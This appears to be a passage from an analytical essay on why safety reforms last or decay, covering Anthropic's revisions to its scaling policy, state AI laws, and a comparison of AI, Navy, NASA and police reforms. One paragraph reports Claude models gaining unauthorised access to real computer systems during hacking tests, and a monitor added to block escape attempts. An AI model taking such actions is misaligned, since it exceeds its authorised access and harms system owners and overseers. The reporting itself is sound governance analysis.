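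- In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It also dropped a fixed safety margin that its tests were supposed to include.
- In March 2025 it abandoned the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. The main pledge was still there: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards.
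- In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third level of security had to stop. It put that level into effect for the first time the same month.

Anthropic gave reasons for each change. For example, it said that rushed tests can be worse than late ones, and it thought the main dangers at the third level did not come from employees stealing a model. But someone who compared each version only with the previous one would have underestimated how far the policy had moved since 2023, a mistake similar to the one involved in the normalisation of deviance.

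### Why Anthropic changed it, and the reply

The first of three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it had supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

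The second reason was that the US government had come to favour competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. The third was that one company might not be able to achieve the highest levels of security. Anthropic cited a RAND report's statement that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

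Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The author accepted that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

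The 2023 text supports this defence only in part. In it, Anthropic said it would update the policy but expected most updates to be incremental. It mentioned a "substantial loosening" only for an extreme emergency, and only after consulting governments. Its example was a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, which is far more extreme than ordinary commercial competition.

Some of the anger concerned what employees had said about the policy rather than its text. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on LessWrong, recalled Anthropic staff saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. This is one person's account, but it illustrates a risk for any organisation that can revise its own rules. Staff may believe a rule is permanent, and tell outsiders so, even though the board can change it at its next meeting.

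### Whether one company can keep such a promise

Anthropic argues more broadly that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. It says that if careful companies pause, careless ones will set the pace of development, and the companies that paused will lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Suppose three companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that at least one does is about 5.9 per cent (1 − 0.98³). If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Stopping makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the risk from each of the other two above about 3 per cent.

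A pause could have that effect if the company's safety research had been protecting everyone, or if its best researchers left for a careless competitor. It could also have the opposite effect by giving governments and rivals a reason to be more careful. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its 2023 announcement, which is some evidence for the second possibility. If they did so because of Anthropic's promise, weakening the promise could influence them too.

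The argument is most convincing for safeguards that no company can build alone. A company that promises to meet an impossible standard is in effect promising to stop development indefinitely, and investors and staff would press the board hard to break that promise. Similar pressure led to Sam Altman's return to OpenAI within a week of the directors dismissing him. A modest commitment that a company keeps can protect people better than a strict one that it abandons on realising what compliance requires.

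However, if every company may relax its safeguards because a rival has done so, one careless release could weaken the rules at all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit this, as would Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures. Both promises depend on companies judging each other's safeguards from outside, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply.

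Anthropic changed its rule before the rule required it to stop. This makes the change look more like a rewrite begun when a model was already close to the limit than an excuse for a particular launch.

### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic still slowed some of its work after dropping its pledge, according to its own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April, it froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains its models, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and used those again only after fixing them. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. These measures are evidence against the explanation that Anthropic dropped the pledge because it no longer wanted to slow down.

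On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside testing environment had been open to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, which Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported. Anthropic paused the riskier training environments for several weeks.

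By the end of August, both kinds of testing and most of the training had resumed, though some training environments were still paused. Anthropic's own tests now included an added monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a person. Outside testers had to agree to precautions, such as checking before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed.

The revised policy did not clearly require any of this. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, says only that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its specific commitments do not cover. Anthropic therefore acted more strictly than its written policy required, at least for a few months.

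But these pauses do not replace the old pledge. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop before it had a model it could not handle safely, but in 2026 it stopped the tests only after models had broken into real systems. It paused particular tests and training tasks for weeks, and decided for itself when to resume. Nobody yet knows whether it would stop building more powerful models for six months while a competitor moved ahead. This account also comes from Anthropic, although it planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

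Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years. The April changes strengthened outside review by letting the Trust request reviews and approve the reviewers. In July the company narrowed access to completely unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200 employees.

In July, Anthropic also edited its definition of AI that can automate research. A model that meets the definition counts as "highly capable", which triggers the remaining commitments to delay and can also trigger outside review. Under the new wording, the threshold is not met if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down enough to keep overall progress steady. Edits like this can change when a commitment applies, though they attract less attention than deleting one.

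### What state laws add

Some of these policies now have legal counterparts. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

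These laws are better suited to stopping companies from quietly neglecting their commitments than from formally weakening them. A company breaks the law if it quietly stops running the tests in its framework, but it may be complying if it openly replaces them with easier tests, explains why and then follows the new version. California does not set a level of danger at which every company must stop. It also gives companies 30 days after a change to publish it, so critics may learn of a weaker rule only after it has taken effect.

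The legal duties also may not cover the document in dispute. Anthropic says it addresses state requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework with its own process for updates and approval. If the legal document is less demanding than the voluntary one, a company can weaken the voluntary one without changing what the state can enforce.

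Independent audits would help show whether a company follows its own rules, but SB 53 does not require them. Anthropic has promised to commission a review about once a year of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewers will not judge whether those procedures made its models safer, and the board could remove the promise in the next version of the policy. Anthropic's board could drop the pause pledge after consulting a trust that had no power to refuse, whereas a city that wants to end a consent decree early has to persuade a judge.

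## Which conditions separated the reforms that lasted

The legal form of a rule explains only part of why it survives. Anthropic could drop its pause pledge because the pledge was its own policy. But the Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has lasted for decades even though it is also only a policy, set out in a manual that the Navy can rewrite.

The table compares 14 reforms on six conditions that might explain why some lasted and others didn't. "Unknown" means there is no clear public evidence, and "n/a" means the condition does not apply.

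| Case | Control of money | Stop authority | Who can remove the safety head | Legal basis | Outside verification | Teaching of past failures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's 1986 safety office | Field safety staff depended on the activities they checked | No | Unknown | Administrator's decision | Advisory reviews | No | Office survived without the intended authority |
| NASA's technical authorities | Money from outside the programmes they judge | Partial; senior officials can overrule them | Unknown | NASA rules | Advisory reviews | Unknown | Survived; mixed record on Starliner |
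| SUBSAFE | Separate from the programme manager | Yes | Unknown | Navy manual and contracts | Mostly the Navy's own auditors | Yes | Lasted, after a decline and repair in the 1980s |
| Naval Reactors | Director | Director sets the limits for operation | Unknown; eight-year term | Statute | Occasional outside reviews | Yes | Lasted |
| Microsoft's central security team | Unknown | Could insist on a review; power to block a release unclear | Unknown | Company policy | None regular | Partly | Process survived on paper; team broken up in 2014 |
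| Pittsburgh police | Unknown | n/a | Mayor | Consent decree, now ended | Court monitor, now gone | Unknown | Intact after a year; use of force rose later |
| Los Angeles police | Unknown | n/a | Unknown | Consent decree, now ended | Court monitor, then a civilian board | Unknown | One safeguard weakened under supervision; later record unclear |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Unknown | Yes, over releases | Unknown | Agreements with two states | Meetings with a state attorney general | Unknown | Powers better protected since 2025; no known delay |
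| OpenAI's safety teams | Management | Unclear | Management | Company policy | Assessors chosen by OpenAI | Unknown | Three closed; fate of the fourth disputed |
| Google DeepMind's responsibility team | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Company policy | Unknown | Unknown | Move announced in 2026; too early to judge |
| Meta's AI security group | Unknown | Unknown | Management | Company policy | Unknown | Unknown | Gone within about four months |
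| US AI testing centre | Congress | No | White House, in practice | No statute of its own | Unknown | Unknown | Testing continued; public reports stopped |
| Google's ban on weapons work | n/a | n/a | n/a | Company policy | Unknown | Unknown | Formally reversed in 2025 |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Unknown | Company's own decision | Unknown | Company policy | Unknown | Unknown | Formally reversed in 2026 |

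The two Navy programmes have the best records and met most of the conditions. The table is missing the most information for the AI companies, but a company could quickly fill many of its gaps by publishing who sets its safety team's budget and who can dismiss the team's head.

### Exceptions to each condition

NASA's 1986 safety office shows why control of funding matters. Its head was senior but did not control the field safety staff's funding. Separate funding is not enough, however, because NASA's later technical authorities had it and Starliner still flew with an unresolved thruster problem. The US testing centre gets its funding from Congress rather than from the companies it tests, but the White House was still able to stop its reports.

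Stop authority also has a clear exception. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but he was back within five days. SUBSAFE's power has probably lasted better because using it is routine. A submarine that fails certification stays in port until somebody fixes the problem, without any change in the Navy's leadership.

A safety head who is hard to remove is freer to annoy people, but long service can also hide how much a reform depends on one person. Pittsburgh's reforming police chief stayed for almost ten years, and officers used force more often in the years after he left. Naval Reactors reduces this danger by writing down the reason for every technical requirement, so a new director can see why each one exists.

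A legal basis makes a reform harder to cancel, but somebody still has to apply the reform. Los Angeles weakened its complaints rule while a federal court was supervising its police. NASA had a right to simulator data from Boeing but did not exercise it.

Outside verification achieves little if the organisation can ignore the results. Auditors told NASA in 1990 how to fix its safety funding, but NASA did not follow their advice. The monitor in Pittsburgh had more influence because a judge could keep the city under supervision until it complied.

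Both Navy programmes taught their staff about past accidents. NASA had a database of lessons from earlier projects, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers could choose whether to use it. Compulsory training can also fail. Microsoft required its engineers to take security training every year but still left an old signing key in use.

### Conditions that need each other

These exceptions suggest that some of the conditions work only in combination. The power to stop a launch is of little use to an engineer who cannot see the test results or doesn't know enough to interpret them. Starliner's technical authorities could withhold their agreement, but for years nobody noticed that the design violated one of their own requirements.

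A safety office also needs both its own budget and control over waivers. Without control over waivers, it can report that other people are skipping requirements but can't refuse them permission. If it controls waivers but a programme manager pays its staff, it may grant too many.

A long fixed term for the safety head works best with outside checks, because it protects complacent heads as well as good ones from impatient managers.

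The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that Naval Reactors made the engineers who owned the technical requirements responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to a separate office that watched them. This makes it harder for an engineer to treat safety as somebody else's job. Naval Reactors also had a small group of safety specialists at headquarters who provided a second opinion.

### The dispute over central and embedded teams

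Supporters of a central safety team value its independence from product managers and its view of the whole organisation. A central team also makes responsibility clearer. TNW pointed out that regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could hold a named team to account for a decision about a dangerous model, which is harder when several people in different teams share the decision.

Critics usually say that a central team can be independent but still be ignored. TNW also described how such a team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. Its members may hear about a design only after it has become expensive to change.

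Safety specialists embedded in a project team know the work and can raise a problem on the day it appears. But they answer to a manager who has a launch date to meet and may also set their pay. By 2003, the space shuttle programme had moved far towards this arrangement. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the programme decided for itself how much safety oversight it needed, and that careers in safety had lost prestige.

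People in this dispute often confuse where specialists work with who has power over them. In a hybrid arrangement, the specialist sits with the product team every day, but a central office decides her pay and promotion, and only that office can grant a waiver.

Suppose a product manager wants to skip a test two weeks before a release. The specialist knows about it because she was at the planning meeting. She cannot agree to skip it, even if she wants to be helpful, because only the central office can grant the waiver. If she objects, the manager cannot retaliate in her appraisal.

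Several organisations have used parts of this arrangement. Under its original security process, Microsoft assigned each product an adviser from the central team. NASA put its technical authorities in the field centres but funded them separately from the programmes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Naval Reactors regularly moved key headquarters staff into field positions to keep them familiar with operations, training and maintenance.

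The Aerospace Corporation, a research centre funded by the US government, offers a different solution. It checks rockets for the Air Force from the first design requirements until after the flight, and sends a formal letter confirming that each one is ready to launch. It is a separate organisation, but it follows the work closely enough to understand it. In 2003 it had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories.

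The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches with these checks, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. The checks may not explain all of the difference, because the Air Force may have chosen more reliable rockets or spent more on each launch.

In a hybrid, product teams may see the specialist as an informer and stop inviting her to meetings. The central office rarely sees her at work, so it may reward her for paperwork. After several years she may also feel more loyal to her product team than to the office that pays her. Moving her regularly would help with that, but the team would lose some of her knowledge with each move.

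A hybrid is also easy to dismantle without attracting attention. An executive could hand the specialists' appraisals to the product managers without changing anyone's desk or job title. The hybrid still seems the best of the three arrangements for most organisations, although the evidence comes from cases and not from a direct comparison of accident rates.

### Who has a reason to defend a reform

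None of the six conditions covers whether anyone would defend the reform. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined this question for American laws in six areas, including taxes, farm subsidies and airline deregulation. He concluded that lasting reforms break up the arrangements that supported the old policy and change the politics around it. For example, Kelman (2008) noted in *How to sustain reforms* that airline deregulation abolished the agency that had defended the old system.

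Patashnik told the podcast host Matt Grossmann that a law is more likely to last if it creates groups with a stake in keeping it, encourages people or businesses to make investments that are hard to reverse, and divides or weakens its opponents. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, created such a group. President Johnson was confident that older people would mobilise to protect it, according to Patashnik and Zelizer, and it has been a great political success.

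Safety reforms are at a disadvantage because their benefits are spread across many people, while the losses fall on a few managers who miss their deadlines. Patashnik told Grossmann that policies with this pattern are likely to run into trouble. The people helped also mostly don't know it, since nobody can identify the passengers who would have died in an accident that did not happen.

SUBSAFE had stronger support than most safety reforms. Shipyards had trained inspectors and built record systems for it, and many of the people who approved a submarine had to go to sea in it. In Cincinnati the police union agreed to reform, and the results were better than in Pittsburgh, where the union had fought the decree.

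A reorganisation can cause damage even when the rules stay the same, partly because a central safety team is often the only group in a company whose jobs and reputations depend on the reform. If the company disperses the team, its members get new managers and new goals, and there may be nobody left whose career suffers when the reform fades.

Survival figures suggest that government programmes are most at risk in their early years. Patashnik cited research that put the chance of a federal programme changing or ending at about 4 or 5 per cent a year in its first decade. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would change or end within ten years. Most of the AI companies' reforms date from 2023 or later, so they are still well within their first decade.

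A law can also survive while losing important parts. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, is still in force, but Patashnik noted that several measures economists had counted on to control costs did not last. Similarly, NASA kept its headquarters safety office between the two shuttle accidents but dropped inspections and lost experienced staff.

A reform that would last as a law could still be fragile in a company, because repealing a law takes a public vote, while a company can reorganise a team by email. Congress also abolished the airline regulator, but a company cannot similarly remove the people who want to launch products.

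### Research on lasting change

Studies of ordinary organisational change support some of these ideas. In *No going back*, Buchanan, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2005) reviewed research on why some changes last and others decay. They found 11 groups of factors, including leadership, money, organisational politics, timing and how well the change fits the organisation. They could not say which mattered most, because that depended on the organisation and its history.

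One study followed the British chemicals company ICI over many years and found that two of its divisions went back to older ways after senior managers left. Another study, on quality programmes in manufacturing, estimated that a company needs eight to ten years to embed one. If safety reforms take as long, a company that changes its safety leadership every two years would need four or five leaders in a row to continue the same work.

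Buchanan and colleagues said that their review was not systematic, and that much of the research behind it relied on single cases or interviews with senior managers. Their list of 11 factors is also long enough to explain almost any result after the event. But they also pointed out that decay is sometimes desirable. An organisation that preserves every old procedure may have no time for better ones.

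Health care has more measurements of whether changes last because governments and charities often pay for a new programme and then stop. Dopp, Bongard and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal progress toward sustainment*, studied 66 American organisations given grants to provide a particular treatment for young people with drug or alcohol problems. They estimated that 71 per cent were still providing it when the grants ended, and 33 per cent about five years later, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 19 to 48 per cent.

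The decline closely matched the one in an earlier study of the same treatment, even though researchers had spent the decade between the two studies learning what helps programmes survive. Stable funding was linked to survival. Organisations that kept the treatment also had more certified clinicians when their grant ended, an average of 2.5 compared with about one at those that stopped. A safety reform that depends on a single trained reviewer is probably fragile too.

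Other health-care reviews found different rates:

- In *Systematic Review of Organizational Strategies to Promote the Sustainability and Scale-Up*, a review of mental health programmes for young people, 41 per cent of the studies reported that a programme continued beyond its initial funding.
- Herlitz, MacIntyre and colleagues (2020), in *The sustainability of public health interventions in schools*, found that none of 18 school programmes continued in full. Only one stopped completely, and parts of the other 17 survived in some schools.
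- Wiltsey Stirman, Kimberly and colleagues (2012), in *The sustainability of new programs and innovations*, reviewed 125 studies and found that partial continuation was more common than full continuation. Where independent observers checked the quality of the work, fewer than half of the staff they observed were still following the programme closely.

The results vary partly because the studies define survival differently. A company that has partly kept a safety reform may have dropped some useless paperwork, or it may have kept the review meetings and dropped the veto. A single survival rate would count both as the same result.

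Herlitz and colleagues also found no clear link between good evidence that a programme worked and whether it lasted. Teachers gave more weight to improvements they could see in their pupils. This is discouraging for safety teams, because prevented accidents are hard to see.

*Built to last?* (Zurynski, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023), a later review of 124 health-care studies, counted how often the studies reported factors that helped or hindered the survival of reforms. Leadership and support came up in 49 per cent of the studies, training and supervision in 44 per cent, and staffing or turnover in 40 per cent. A reorganisation can disrupt all three at once. The percentages don't measure how large each factor's effect was.

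Experiments would be better evidence, but there are very few. *A systematic review to determine the effect of strategies*, which covered programmes to prevent chronic disease, included only three studies that tested ways of keeping the programmes going. The results favoured the tested strategy in two of the three.

### Why the comparison cannot settle the causes

Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only 14 rows. Those rows come from ten organisations, some of which influenced each other. NASA, for example, based part of its later reform on the Navy's.

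The conditions also tend to occur together. Naval Reactors has a long-serving director, legal protection, control of its own money and a tradition of teaching old accidents. Its record doesn't show which of these it could safely lose. The conditions may all result from something else, such as leaders who care about safety and would have done well with a different structure.

Reforms that outsiders demanded are useful evidence because the organisation did not adopt them simply out of enthusiasm. The police reforms are the closest example. Their results differed between cities, but so did local politics, crime and leadership, which makes it hard to tell what caused the different results.

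Many of the cases are also well known because something went wrong, and hindsight can make their weaknesses look obvious. In health-care research, by contrast, there is much less evidence about failure than about survival. Only eight of the 124 studies in the review by Zurynski and colleagues covered programmes that had stopped.

The table is therefore better for finding weak points than for predicting which reforms will last. There are good reasons to worry about a safety team that lacks its own money, a veto and access to data, but a team with all three could still fail for a reason that none of the columns covers.

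### Checking an invented reorganisation

Suppose a company makes pumps that deliver medicine to hospital patients. Its central safety team has 30 people and can hold back any software release. It held back 4 of the last 40. The company then closes the team and moves 28 of its members into three product divisions, leaving two in a central office.

An outsider should not judge the change in the first few weeks. *Longitudinal exploration of the delivery of care*, a study of advice to pregnant women about alcohol, found that care declined after staff lost the support of a special programme. For most measures the decline seemed to level off about 30 weeks after the support ended. Safety work may follow a different pattern, but a check after 18 months would catch a decline of that kind. These answers would point in different directions:

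- Budget: if a central fund pays for the specialists and their test equipment, that points to transfer. If each division pays and can cut the money to meet its own targets, that points to reversion.
- Staff: 27 people still doing safety work full time would be a good sign. It would be a bad sign if all 28 were still on the staff list but half of them now spent most of the week building new features.
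- Stop authority: in a transfer, a specialist can still hold back a release, and only the central office can grant a waiver. In a reversion, she can only "raise concerns" with the division's manager.
- Information: the specialists should still see fault reports from all three divisions. If each one sees only her own division's reports, nobody may notice that the same battery is failing in three different pumps.
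- Published reports: a transfer is more likely if the company still publishes the same figures on the same dates. A report that arrives on time but no longer gives the number of unresolved hazards points to reversion.
- Decisions against the schedule: the company should still be delaying some releases. If there are no delays, and the records show that managers rejected several requests for them, the specialists have probably lost their influence.

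Real answers are likely to be mixed. Suppose the budget, staff and information are adequate, but division managers can now grant waivers. The specialists have lost a power, so this is not a transfer. It becomes a reversion only when managers start using waivers to skip checks that the team used to insist on. An outsider should ask for the list of waivers before deciding whether that has happened.

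A short run of releases without a delay would be weak evidence that anything had changed. The old team held back 10 per cent of releases, so if the specialists were still just as strict and the software just as risky, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of no delays in 20 releases (0.9^20). Over 40 releases, the chance would fall to about 1.5 per cent. To find out why the delays had stopped, the outsider could compare the faults that the specialists found before each release with those that hospitals reported afterwards.
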